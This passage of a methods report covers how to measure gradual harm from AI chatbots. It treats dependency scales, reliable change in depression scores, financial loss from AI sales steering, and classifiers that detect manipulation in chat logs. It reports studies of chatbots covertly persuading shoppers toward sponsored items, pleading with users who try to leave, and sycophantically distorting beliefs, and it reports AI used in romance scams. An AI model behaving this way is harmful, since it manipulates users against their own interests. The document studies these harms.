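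The LLM-D12, a 12-question scale, separates instrumental dependency (needing the AI for tasks and decisions) from relationship dependency. But the relationship half, as printed in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026), includes the statement that AI makes socialising more engaging, so someone whose social life has improved would score as more dependent. It also includes feeling less alone when one needs to talk, which overlaps with loneliness scales. Dependency and loneliness scores would therefore correlate partly because both measure some of the same feelings. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026) found one relationship question weak enough to consider removing.

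Other researchers take a scale about human partners and replace the partner with AI. Fang and colleagues did this with the "craving" part of a scale of affective dependence. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* did the same for adolescents and had five experts review the new wording. Expert review can catch confusing questions, but it cannot show that missing a chatbot is the same experience as missing a partner. Practical reliance can also be mistaken for emotional dependence. Few of the young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) used chatbots for companionship, yet the study used questions about feeling anxious or upset without access, which a student might report simply because an essay is due the next morning.

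Scores on these scales usually start near the bottom. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, dependence averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, so most people's scores had little room to fall. A few people could still have scored very high despite the low average. The researchers also took the baseline measurement after a week of use, so it included any dependence that had already formed.

### Behaviour and the timing of surveys

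Self-report is the only direct way to learn how someone feels, but it is less reliable for learning what they do, because people forget, guess, or prefer not to admit to things like staying up until 2 a.m. In the woman's case, the investigator could add a wrist tracker for sleep, a short diary of time spent with other people, and the app's timestamps.

Sleep trackers, message timestamps and diaries each have their own errors. Trackers tend to count lying still as sleep. A message sent at 1 a.m. proves that the user was awake, but not that the app kept her awake. A diary, like a questionnaire, depends on memory, though only of the same day. Because these sources have different errors from a questionnaire, agreement between one of them and a questionnaire is more persuasive than agreement between two questionnaires.

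Inability to stop is harder to observe than heavy use, since a person may use an app for three hours because she enjoys it. Researchers can ask users each Sunday how much they want to use the app that week, then compare the answers with the logs. Repeatedly exceeding one's own limit, or deleting the app and reinstalling it within days, is better evidence of lost control than total hours. *How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation* recommends tracking whether people return for reassurance, how they react when the AI is unavailable and whether they try to cope without it. Researchers can also test how much people will give up for access. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* describes a study in Bogotá in which young adults found AI tools more rewarding than money under some conditions. Kirk and colleagues treated choosing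 to say goodbye to the chatbot as a behavioural sign of attachment.

How often to measure an outcome depends on how fast it changes. Brief questions several times a day work well for mood, because people recall past moods poorly. Monthly surveys work well for depression and social connection. The PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, asks about the previous two weeks, so giving it weekly would cover overlapping periods and add less information than the number of responses suggests.

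Momentary and monthly surveys also measure different things. Kirk and colleagues asked about mood before and after each conversation, and measured emotional and social health only at the start and end of the month. Warmer models improved mood in the moment by about 2.5 points out of 100 compared with colder ones, though this advantage shrank over time. Users' emotional and social health scores did not differ between warmer and colder models. With only the momentary questions, the study would have reported a benefit that the monthly scales alone would have missed.

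For a year-long study, a reasonable compromise is to survey participants monthly, record their sleep and AI use continuously, and ask them questions several times a day for one week each quarter.

### Telling real change from noise

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. Researchers estimate it by giving the same people the same scale twice within a short period (test-retest reliability) or by checking whether people's answers to the questions within a scale are correlated (internal consistency). A perfectly reliable scale has a reliability of 1. A reliable scale is not necessarily valid, just as a bathroom scale can be consistent but always read five kilos too high.

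The reliable change index shows whether one person's score has moved further than measurement error would explain. *suddengains*, which describes software for finding abrupt improvements in therapy records, sets out the usual formula, from the psychologists Jacobson and Truax:

standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability)

standard error of a difference = √2 × standard error of measurement

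reliable change index = (later score − earlier score) / standard error of a difference

An index above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as reliable change, because error alone would produce one that large only 5% of the time.

Suppose the woman's PHQ-9 score rises from 6 to 11 over nine months. *Engagement Patterns and Clinical Outcomes Among Adolescents and Young Adults* gives the PHQ-9 a test-retest reliability of 0.84. If the standard deviation in a comparable population is 5, the standard error of measurement is 5 × √0.16, or 2.0, and the standard error of a difference is 2.83. Her index is 5 / 2.83, or 1.77, which is below the threshold of 1.96. She has crossed the cut-off for moderate depression, but her rise could still be noise. Her score would have to change by more than 5.5 points, which means at least 6 because the PHQ-9 is scored in whole points. The UK's National Health Service uses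 the same threshold, according to *The Effectiveness of Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy (MBCT) in Real-World Healthcare Services*.

The threshold depends on the inputs. With a standard deviation of 4, it drops to 4.4 points, and her rise counts as reliable. Some researchers use internal consistency instead, which is 0.89 for the PHQ-9 and gives a threshold of 4.6 points. An investigator who picks the inputs after seeing her scores can therefore choose whether her rise counts as reliable. Measuring more often is a better way to lower the threshold. Averaging three surveys at the start and three at the end would reduce it to about 3.2 points, if the errors in each survey are independent.

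A reliable change is not necessarily caused by the app. Measurement error alone would produce a "reliable" deterioration in about 250 of every 10,000 users, even if nothing in their lives changed. The number of users who deteriorate therefore means little without the same count from a comparable group.

*How and Why the Choice of Success Criteria Can Impact Therapy* explains another reason why comparing deteriorations with improvements within one group is misleading. Someone who starts with a PHQ-9 score of 3 can easily get worse by 6 points but cannot improve by 6. Among mostly healthy users, a count of reliable changes will therefore show more harm than benefit even when the two are equally common.

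Whether a change matters to the person is separate from whether a survey can reliably detect it. *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference* (Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues, 2021) used data from 1,122 people in two depression trials to find the change at which a patient had a 50% chance of feeling better, given how severe their symptoms were at the start. A common rule of thumb for the smallest change that matters on the PHQ-9 is 5 points. The woman's 5-point rise could therefore matter to her and still be too small to separate from noise on two surveys. These thresholds come from depressed patients who were improving, so it is a guess that healthy people would notice a deterioration of the same size.

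### When slow change distorts the measurements

When people change what they count as "lonely", their questionnaire scores stay flat while their behaviour changes. The woman might tick "sometimes" for feeling left out in January, when she saw friends for five hours a week, and "sometimes" again in September, when she saw them for three. Her answers would also match if she were really content with less company, so the investigator needs a way to distinguish the two cases. One way is to include a short description of a fictional person in every survey and ask how lonely that person is. If users rate the same description as less lonely each time, their standard has changed. Another is to ask users in September how lonely they were in January and compare the answer with what they said in January, though poor memory can also produce a difference.

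Surveying people repeatedly can change their answers. They may report more distress the first time they see a questionnaire than the second, get bored and tick the same column, or start to worry about their chatbot use because someone asks about it every week. The usual sign is a shift in every group, often largest between the first two surveys. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, loneliness fell slightly across all conditions. The researchers noted that the season could explain this, because no group went without a chatbot. Repeated questioning could also explain it. To check for this effect, a study can randomly choose some participants to answer only at the start and end.

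The people who are worst affected may stop answering surveys, which can make the average score improve. Imagine 80 users with a PHQ-9 score of 5 and 20 with a score of 15, an average of 7. If half of the second group leave, the average drops to 6.1 although nobody feels better. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled in the trial by Fang and colleagues, 981 were in the final sample. The researchers excluded anyone who missed three daily tasks in a row or returned a survey more than 72 hours late, as a person in crisis might well do. Kirk and colleagues kept 91% of those who started and found no difference in dropout between versions of the chatbot. That is reassuring, although different kinds of people could still have left each group. Investigators should compare the last scores of those who left with the scores of those who stayed, and try to get those who left to answer even two questions.

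A scale built to detect illness can also miss a harm that is not an illness. Someone might come to ask a chatbot about every decision, from what to text a sister to whether to change jobs, and still score zero on the PHQ-9. A few newer scales include questions about this reliance. One item in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* is about asking AI for answers "without thinking for myself first". But people who have lost some independence of judgement may not judge that loss accurately. A better measure is a task in which participants make several decisions alone, then see advice from an AI that is sometimes wrong, while the researcher records how often they abandon a correct answer. Repeating the task every few months would show whether they defer more. Delegation is not harmful in itself, and few people mind losing the ability to do long division, so the definition of harm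 has to specify which kinds of judgement matter.

### Estimating mental states from a user's text

Since chat logs often already exist, researchers could use software to try to infer users' mental states from what they typed instead of giving them questionnaires. This would let a study cover the period before it began and include people who would have dropped out of a survey.

The evidence so far suggests that chat histories are a poor basis for judging whether a particular person is depressed. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, collected 187,093 conversations from 766 people who had also completed the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire. On average, the 195 people who scored 10 or more had a larger share of conversations about mental health than the rest (5.7% against 3.1%), used words such as "I" and "me" more, and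 sent more of their chats between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. (14.2% against 9.7%). But the groups overlapped heavily. The best statistical model had an AUROC of 0.591, meaning that given a random person from each group, it would rank the one with the higher PHQ-8 score as more depressed about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

At its default setting, the model flagged 49% of the people with high scores, and 34% of the people it flagged had high scores. That is about 95 correct flags and 184 false ones in this sample. A quarter of the whole sample had high scores, so being flagged made a high score only slightly more likely. The test was also hard because the PHQ-8 covers two weeks and the chat histories covered much longer. A more capable model that reads whole conversations might do better, but it would also need to be checked against people's own answers.

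Mitchell and colleagues point out that a user may have a symptom she never mentions. Over long periods, the opposite error is just as likely. As a user comes to trust a chatbot, she may tell it more about her sadness without being any sadder, and a text score would show her getting worse. She may also pick up the chatbot's vocabulary. Sehgal and colleagues found that ChatGPT's replies alone contained some information about the user's depression score, so a text score that includes both sides of the conversation partly measures the chatbot.

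To validate a text score for cumulative harm, researchers need to repeatedly survey people whose chats were not used to build the model. They should test whether changes in each person's text score track changes in that person's survey answers, because a model can distinguish depressed people from others and still fail to detect when a depressed person gets worse. The score also has to be validated for each language and group of users in the investigation. Until then, it can help reviewers choose which conversations to read first, but it should not count as evidence that a particular user deteriorated.

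## Measuring financial loss that builds up gradually

The financial loss from manipulation is the extra money a person pays because of it, minus what the extra purchases are worth to that person, plus any resulting costs, such as interest or late fees. Spending is easier to measure than loneliness or dependence because payments have dates and amounts. Working out how much of it was a loss is harder, because people usually get something for their money and would have spent part of it anyway.

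### How AI could drain money slowly

The best evidence concerns shopping assistants. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent readers to choose an e-book using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with the search page, which ranked those books near the top, and only slightly more often (26.8%) with a chatbot that merely listed them first. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% did. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label reduced this only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. A chatbot told to hide its intent was less persuasive, at 40.7%, but only 14.6% of its users noticed any bias.

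This is strong evidence of steering, but not of financial loss. Nobody paid for the books, and the sponsored ones were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the rest. To estimate loss, an investigator needs to know how much more people pay, or how much less they get, because of the steering. Suppose sponsored products cost $4 more than equally good alternatives, and a shopper buys 50 things a year through the assistant. Persuasion raised the choice of sponsored books by about 34 percentage points compared with the same chatbot without persuasion. At that rate, it would cost the shopper about $69 a year. This assumes that persuasion works as well over 50 purchases as it did in one session, but shoppers might learn to distrust the assistant.

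An assistant can also steer people through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) simulates an assistant that asks mainly about features on which a sponsored product does well. The shopper answers truthfully and the recommendation follows from the answers, yet the product can be worse than an alternative by the shopper's own standards. The test had no human participants, so it is evidence that the method can work but doesn't measure how much it costs people.

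*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven field experiments that measured customers' spending on a large international shopping site. A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3% compared with no live help, while AI-written advertising had no detectable effect. Across the four uses that raised sales, the gain was about $5 per customer a year, and newer and lower-spending customers responded most. Returns and ratings did not get worse, which is some evidence that the AI did not push people into bad purchases, although many people keep things they regret buying. Two of the researchers were consultants to the company and one was its employee.

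In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) tested Javo, a sales chatbot trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. On 85 websites that take orders or bookings, offering visitors Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10% after refunds, compared with no chatbot (95% interval 5.1% to 14.9%). The paper comes from the company that makes Javo, so the result needs independent replication. Even if the figure is right, the extra revenue is not necessarily a loss to shoppers, who may have found something useful or bought it on this site instead of another. The experiments measured sales only on the sites themselves, so they cannot distinguish new spending from spending that moved from elsewhere.

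The nearest evidence on trading prompts is the finance task in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. Participants divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 for the Americans, between a steady fund and a risky one. They then either read cards that favoured one fund or talked to a chatbot instructed to favour one. Those who talked to the chatbot were more likely to switch sides and to stake a small bonus, $1 in the US, on their choice. Telling the chatbot to use manipulative tactics did not increase the staking any more than giving it a hidden goal alone. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), a trial with 233 people, similarly found that chatbots with hidden incentives shifted people's preferences towards harmful options, including in financial decisions, and that adding established manipulation strategies did not increase the harm. Neither study measured what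 daily prompts do to a real trading account over months.

Confidence fraud can take a person's entire savings. In a romance-baiting scam, a fraudster builds an online relationship over weeks or months, then steers the victim to a fake investment site. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations, many of them trafficked. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT in their daily work, mostly to translate, polish and draft messages. But senior staff still ran the final stage, in which the victim hands over the money. Interviewees also said trafficked labour was cheaper than full automation.

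Gressel and colleagues also had 22 volunteers chat with two partners for a week without telling them that one was an AI. At the end, 46% of the volunteers (about ten people) installed a harmless app at the AI's request, compared with 18% (about four) at the human's. The two partners recommended different apps. The human partners had only six hours of training, so experienced fraudsters might have done better.

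The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints related to AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of this and romance fraud for $19 million. Complaints are counted as AI-related only because they refer to AI, so the figures leave out victims who did not know that AI was involved and include cases where AI may have mattered little. Each complaint has only one crime type, so a romance scam that ended in a fake investment may count as investment fraud. The figures also don't show how much victims would have lost without AI.

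Investigators have to rely more on inference when they study companion subscriptions and in-app purchases. The four-week trials of companion chatbots described earlier measured mood, attachment and dependence. An attached user might well pay for a higher subscription tier or a virtual gift, but attachment alone does not show that they did. For gambling offers that AI tailors to each customer, investigators can start with gambling research from before modern chatbots, which links heavy spending to hardship but does not cover the offers themselves.

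### What each data source misses

| Source | Useful for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Bank and card transactions | The date, amount and recipient of each payment | The items bought, cash, accounts at other banks, and sellers behind an intermediary such as PayPal or an app store |
| Platform records | Items, prices, offers and the messages before each purchase | Spending elsewhere, income and debts |
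| Credit files | Loans, card balances and missed payments | Loans from family, shrinking savings, and small purchases paid in full |
| Surveys | Regret, reasons for buying and informal borrowing | Accurate totals, especially from people who hide or forget their spending |
| Fraud complaints | Large losses that the victim recognises as fraud | Victims who never notice or never report it, and small losses from lawful products |

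The steering in the e-book experiment would be almost invisible in bank records, because people would still buy one book from the same shop. An investigator would need the platform's records to see which book the chatbot promoted and what the alternatives cost. But those records would not show whether the shopper had missed a rent payment, so the investigator needs to link them to the shopper's bank records, with the shopper's consent.

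Records from a short period can also mislead. Gressel and colleagues describe how fraudsters let victims make small, real withdrawals from the fake investment site to build confidence. A bank statement from that stage would make the investment look successful.

### Gambling in bank records

The best example of how to relate the amount of exposure to hardship is *The association between gambling and financial, social, and health outcomes* (Muggleton, Parpart and colleagues, 2021), which used anonymous records from Lloyds Banking Group, the UK's largest retail bank. Surveys had struggled to measure this relationship because serious gambling problems are rare and people report their gambling spending inaccurately. A 2010 British survey of 7,756 people, for example, based its estimate of disordered gambling on fewer than 100 cases.

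The researchers defined dose as the share of a person's monthly spending that went on gambling. In a random sample of 102,195 customers in 2018, they compared gambling in one month with hardship in the next. The delay matters because money spent on gambling cannot also be spent on a hobby or saved, so a link within the same month could reflect only that trade-off. For rarer outcomes, such as unemployment and death, they followed about 6.5 million customers active in 2013. They tracked a further 101,151 people from 2012 to 2018 to see how gambling changed over time.

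In 2018, 43% of customers made at least one electronic gambling payment. The median gambler spent £125 over the year, but the mean was £1,345 because a small group spent far more.

After adjusting for age, gender and income, the researchers found that a 10-percentage-point rise in gambling's share of spending was associated with 51.5% more payday loans and 97.5% more missed mortgage payments. The rate of payday loans rose from 0.97% to 1.47%. The same rise in gambling was associated with 11.5% more nights awake, which the researchers inferred from payments between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. Among 44-year-old women, those who gambled 30% of their money had a five-year risk of death of 69 in 10,000, compared with 50 in 10,000 for those who did not gamble.

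Many of the associations with financial hardship were stronger once gambling passed about 3.6% of monthly spending, or £72 for someone who spends £2,000 a month. That threshold may not apply to shopping or companion apps. Heavy gambling could begin quickly. Among 2,168 people who spent more than a tenth of their money on gambling in the second quarter of 2015, around half had already been gambling heavily three years earlier, but 6.9% had not gambled six months before. Annual surveys could miss such a change until long after the money was spent.

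The study does not prove that gambling caused the hardship. Someone may gamble because they are in debt, and a third factor such as illness could lead to both. Measuring hardship a month after the gambling helps only a little, because people who gamble heavily in one month tend to have done so in earlier months too. The data also omit cash, payments through intermediaries such as PayPal, and people without bank accounts. Lloyds helped fund the study but, according to the paper, had no role in the design or analysis beyond supplying the data.

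An investigator could adapt the design to AI by treating the share of a user's spending that goes to a companion app as the dose, and overdrafts, payday loans and missed payments in the following month as the outcomes. Because a payment to the app does not show that the app manipulated anyone, the investigator would also need records of what the app did, such as how often it offered a paid upgrade when the user was upset.

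### Separating habit from preference

Heavy spending, like heavy use, may simply mean that someone likes the product. *Digital Addiction* (2022), by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, used a randomised experiment to separate habit and self-control problems from ordinary preference in social media use. The Hamilton Project, an economic policy group at the Brookings Institution, reports that the experiment ran in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults and covered six platforms, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube.

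Allcott and colleagues tested for habit by offering people a temporary incentive to use social media less. Use stayed lower after the incentive ended, which suggests that past use makes people want to use it more. The researchers tested for self-control problems by letting people limit their own future screen time. The limits reduced use substantially, which suggests a self-control problem because people who are happy with their use have little reason to set limits that would reduce it. Using an economic model, they estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of social media use. They also found signs that people paid little attention to how habits form and were only partly aware of their self-control problems.

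The same tests could work for spending. Researchers could pay some users to spend less through a shopping assistant for a month, then see whether their spending returns to its old level. They could let other users set themselves a monthly cap that takes 24 hours to lift. They could also ask users each month to predict their spending, to see whether they repeatedly underestimate it.

The results of each test could have other explanations. Spending might stay low after the payments end because people discovered they didn't need the products. Some people might set a cap because they think the researchers want them to, although that is less likely if they keep the cap for months.

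Self-control problems do not prove manipulation, since people also overspend in shops with no AI. To test whether manipulation contributes, researchers could also randomise the assistant's behaviour. Half the users would get an assistant that pushes sales, the other half would get the same assistant without the pushes, and a random half of each group could set a spending cap. If the option of a cap reduced spending by $40 a month with the pushes but only $10 without them, that would suggest that the pushes lead people to spend more than they want to. The 31% estimate cannot replace this experiment because it measures time on social media, not money spent through an AI assistant.

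### A worked example

Suppose a shopper's monthly spending through an AI assistant rises steadily over a year. It is $12.50 above the starting level in the first month, $25 above it in the second, and $150 above it in the twelfth. The gross excess is

$12.50 × (1 + 2 + … + 12) = $12.50 × 78 = $975

Comparable users have the same assistant without the sales pushes. Their monthly spending also rises, by $30 over the year, which adds $2.50 × 78, or $195, to their total. Subtracting this from the shopper's extra spending leaves $780. Comparing changes between groups is the idea behind the difference-in-differences method. The shopper's net excess never goes above $120 in a month, so a bank alert set at $150 of unusual spending would never go off.

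The shopper also received goods for the $780. If the extra purchases were worth 40 cents to her per dollar spent, their total value was $312 and her loss was $468. An investigator could estimate this value by offering to buy some of the items back at different prices. Salvi and colleagues used a simple version of this test, letting people keep their chosen book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, depending on the group, and persuasion made no significant difference to that share.

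Suppose the shopper put the extra $780 on a credit card that charges 2% interest a month and repaid none of it that year. Each month's spending goes on the card at the end of the month. Interest adds about $60, which brings the loss to $528. The interest applies to the full $780 because she borrowed all of it, even though she got something for the money. If she pays only the interest for another year, she loses about $200 more.

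The result depends heavily on the comparison. The table uses the same 40% value and 2% interest throughout, and the figures for the other comparisons are invented.

| Comparison | Their monthly rise by month 12 | Excess left | Loss after value and interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own starting level | $0 | $975 | $660 |
| Similar people with no assistant | $10 | $910 | $616 |
| Similar users without the sales pushes | $30 | $780 | $528 |
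| Similar users without the pushes who also moved house | $120 | $195 | $132 |

If the shopper moved house that year, the last row is the fairest comparison, and most of the apparent loss disappears. If she didn't move, using that row would hide most of the harm. Each $10 difference in the comparison group's final monthly rise changes the excess by $65, so a small error in matching people can change the result more than the interest does.

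The comparison group's average is also little help in judging how unusual one shopper is. If the rises in monthly spending among users without the pushes follow a bell curve with an average of $30 and a standard deviation of $100, about 12% of those users would spend at least $150 more per month. The $780 is therefore weak evidence that the pushes caused anything for this shopper alone. The same average difference across thousands of well-matched users would be much stronger evidence of an effect on the group.

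### Harm that total spending hides

The shopper might spend $780 more through the assistant and $780 less on everything else. Her total spending would not change, but she could be worse off if she had cut back by cancelling her insurance or stopping her pension contributions. Muggleton and colleagues found that people who gambled more spent less on insurance and contributed less to pensions. An investigator should therefore look at what the new spending replaced.

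Debt helps show whether someone could afford the spending. A person with $20,000 in savings may barely notice a loss of $780, while a person with none may need a payday loan. An investigator who counts only dollars would treat these losses as equal, so the investigator should also record new borrowing, its interest rate and the fall in savings.

Missed payments can reveal a gradual loss that no single purchase shows, as with the shopping app customer whose rent payment failed. They also have dates, so investigators can check whether the extra spending came first. But people miss payments for many reasons, including losing a job or forgetting. A missed payment is better evidence when income had not fallen and the shortfall was smaller than that month's extra spending.

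Regret can reveal a loss even when a person has no debt and their total spending is normal, though it may appear only after they learn about the manipulation. In the e-book experiment, the share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups exposed to persuasion once the researchers revealed which books were sponsored. With the search page, the change was only 1.2 points and could have been chance. Most people who had kept their book still wanted it, so persuasion does not always lead to regret.

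An investigator should ask about regret both before and after explaining what the AI did. Regret is less useful for measuring harm from trading, where it depends on luck. People may deeply regret a sensible investment that fell in value, but not a reckless risk they took because of a chatbot if it happened to make money.

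## Detecting manipulation in real and simulated conversations

Bank records can show that a shopper spent more, and a sleep tracker can show that the woman with the companion app slept less, but an investigator needs the conversations to see what the AI wrote. Nine months of nightly use can produce tens of thousands of messages, too many for anyone to read closely, so most of the work is turning them into a dated count of what the app did.

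### From transcripts to labels

Logs come either from the company or from users, who can often export their history and donate it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses chats from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some uploaded their chats through a survey. Others went through the Human Line Project, a support organisation, which removed identifying details before passing the chats on. Donated logs often have gaps, because people delete chats or use more than one account. For nine of the 19 people, the researchers could not tell which model had written the replies. An investigator should list such gaps and preserve every timestamp.

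Each behaviour needs a definition narrow enough for two strangers to apply it the same way. "Emotional pressure" is too vague, while "After the user says she is leaving, the app expresses sadness, loneliness or need" is better, especially with examples of messages that count and messages that don't ("Sleep well!" doesn't). Moore and colleagues began with 53 behaviours and kept 28 after several rounds of trial labelling. They defined the chatbot's behaviours separately from the user's. This matters because only the chatbot's behaviours can be used to measure exposure. The definitions also need a rule for role play, since a character who begs in a story the user asked for is not necessarily manipulating anyone.

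At least two people should then label the same sample by hand without seeing each other's answers. Their raw agreement can mislead when a behaviour is rare, because two people who mark every message "absent" always agree. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. If two people each find pleas in 5% of messages and agree on 94% of messages, kappa is only 0.37, because they would agree on 90.5% by chance alone.

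The investigator can use the labelled sample to train a classifier, or can give a language model the definitions and examples and ask it to label everything. Moore and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash read each message along with the three before it and score how well it matched each definition from 0 to 10. A score of 7 usually counted as a match, but the most serious behaviours required a 9, which reduces false flags but misses more real cases. On a test of 560 messages, kappa between the model and the majority of human labellers was 0.57, close to the 0.61 among the humans. Kappa was only 0.08 for one behaviour, the chatbot misrepresenting its abilities. An investigator should therefore report the errors for each behaviour separately, using messages that were not used to write the instructions.

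### Why nearly all flags can be false

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a classifier catches, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. A specificity of 95% is far too low for finding rare behaviour.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations contains a threat by the chatbot to end the friendship. An investigator runs a classifier with 95% specificity and 90% sensitivity over 100,000 conversations.

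| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat present | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Threat absent | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 flags, or 1.8%, are correct. Reporting the share of flagged conversations as the rate of threats would overstate the true rate about fiftyfold. Specificity would have to be about 99.91% for half the flags to be correct.

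If the error rates are known, a standard formula recovers the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives the correct rate of 0.1%. But if the investigator uses a specificity of 95.1% by mistake, the estimate rises to 0.22%, and with 94.9% it is negative. Testing the classifier on 1,000 harmless conversations would leave a margin of error in the specificity of about 1.4 percentage points either way, which is too large for the formula to be useful for behaviour this rare.

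It is safer to have people read the flagged conversations, which would take about 170 hours at two minutes each. A second classifier with the same error rates could cut the list to 331 conversations, 81 of them real cases of manipulation, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Two language models may well misclassify the same role play. Reviewers should also read a sample of unflagged conversations to check for cases the classifier missed.

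Moore and colleagues checked their most sensitive labels this way. Two of them read all 133 messages that the model had flagged as expressing a user's violent thoughts and confirmed 82 (62%). For suicidal thoughts, they confirmed 69 of 81 (85%). The chats came from people with severe experiences, who probably expressed such thoughts more often than ordinary users do. Among ordinary users, a larger share of the flags would therefore be false.

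### Combining sessions and keeping track of time

The app often pleads in the woman's chats, so false flags are less of a problem there. The harder task is to add up hundreds of sessions without distorting the trend. The invented figures below show how many times the app pleaded, out of the number of times it could have.

| Months | Attempts to leave | Pleas | Pleas per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
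| 1 to 3 | 90 | 45 | 50 |
| 4 to 6 | 110 | 80 | 73 |
| 7 to 9 | 150 | 125 | 83 |

The number of pleas nearly tripled, partly because she tried to leave more often and partly because the app pleaded more often when she tried. Only the second increase is evidence that the app's behaviour changed. The investigator should label all nine months with the same version of the classifier, or an update to the classifier could be mistaken for a change in the app.

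Conversation length can also distort results, because many studies count a conversation as positive if any message in it triggers the classifier. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, it will flag about 10% of harmless ten-message conversations but 87% of harmless 200-message ones. Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so this error alone can make manipulation appear to rise with use.

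Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, propose a correction. For a conversation with N messages, of which m triggered the classifier, they calculate the chance that a random selection of K messages would include at least one of the m:

adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

Here C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. With K = 10, a 200-message conversation with two flags scores about 0.10 instead of 1. When Phang and colleagues applied the correction to data from a trial, the pattern across light and heavy users stayed similar, but the heaviest users' scores fell relative to the others'.

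Totals also leave out timing. Mitchell and colleagues compare a user who shows ten signs of distress in one conversation with a user who shows one sign a week for ten weeks. They warn that language models often reason poorly about elapsed time and may rely on the amount of text instead. A classifier that reads each user's messages as one continuous transcript could therefore rate the two users the same.

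The investigator can avoid this by doing the time calculation separately, for example with a running score in which each sign of distress loses half its weight every two weeks. On the first day, the user with ten signs in one conversation scores 10 and the weekly user scores 1. Nine weeks later, the first user's score has fallen to 0.4 and the weekly user's has risen to 3.3. An alarm based on daily counts would catch the first user and miss the second, who may be at higher risk. The two-week figure is arbitrary because nobody knows how quickly such effects fade, so the investigator should choose it in advance and check whether other values change the result.

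### What the large log studies found

Phang and colleagues at OpenAI and MIT ran 25 classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, starting in late 2024. The classifiers flagged emotional content such as pet names or requests for comfort, which is not manipulation in itself. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most triggered a typical classifier in fewer than 1% of their conversations, but a few triggered it in more than half.

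The researchers followed the heavy users for three months and fitted a straight line to the daily share of emotional conversations for each person who had used ChatGPT on at least 14 days. The trend was flat or falling for most people but rising for a minority. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or something else in these people's lives was responsible. People entered the group on a day when they were among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode, so the study missed how their heavy use began. Some of the later decline may also reflect an unusual starting day.

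Rates measured in logs also depend on who chooses a feature. In a separate set of about 400,000 conversations, most classifiers fired 3 to 10 times as often for voice as for text. There was no clear sign of this difference in the four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT, which assigned people to voice or text at random. People who want an emotional conversation may be more likely to choose voice.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring manipulation. They examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, replaces their value judgements, or leads them to act against their own values. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

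Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations with Claude, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential to distort judgements or actions was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. Claude most often risked distorting beliefs through sycophantic validation, and in most of those cases the distortion escalated over the conversation. Users also gave conversations with moderate or severe potential more thumbs-up ratings than average, so user approval is a poor test of whether a system respects people's judgement.

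Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user who sent a message drafted by Claude and then wrote "it wasn't me". They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They consider these figures a likely lower bound, since people who regret something may never return to tell the chatbot. Wrongly flagged conversations could instead make the figures too high.

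The accuracy checks don't rule out such errors. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". If the whole process wrongly rated 0.05% of conversations as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

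The study treated each conversation separately, which is its biggest limitation for measuring cumulative harm. Someone who asked Claude every night for a month whether a partner was "toxic" would appear as 30 unrelated conversations. A second analysis, of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, found that disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. But the pool of conversations changed over time and the analysis did not track individual users, so the researchers could not identify the cause.

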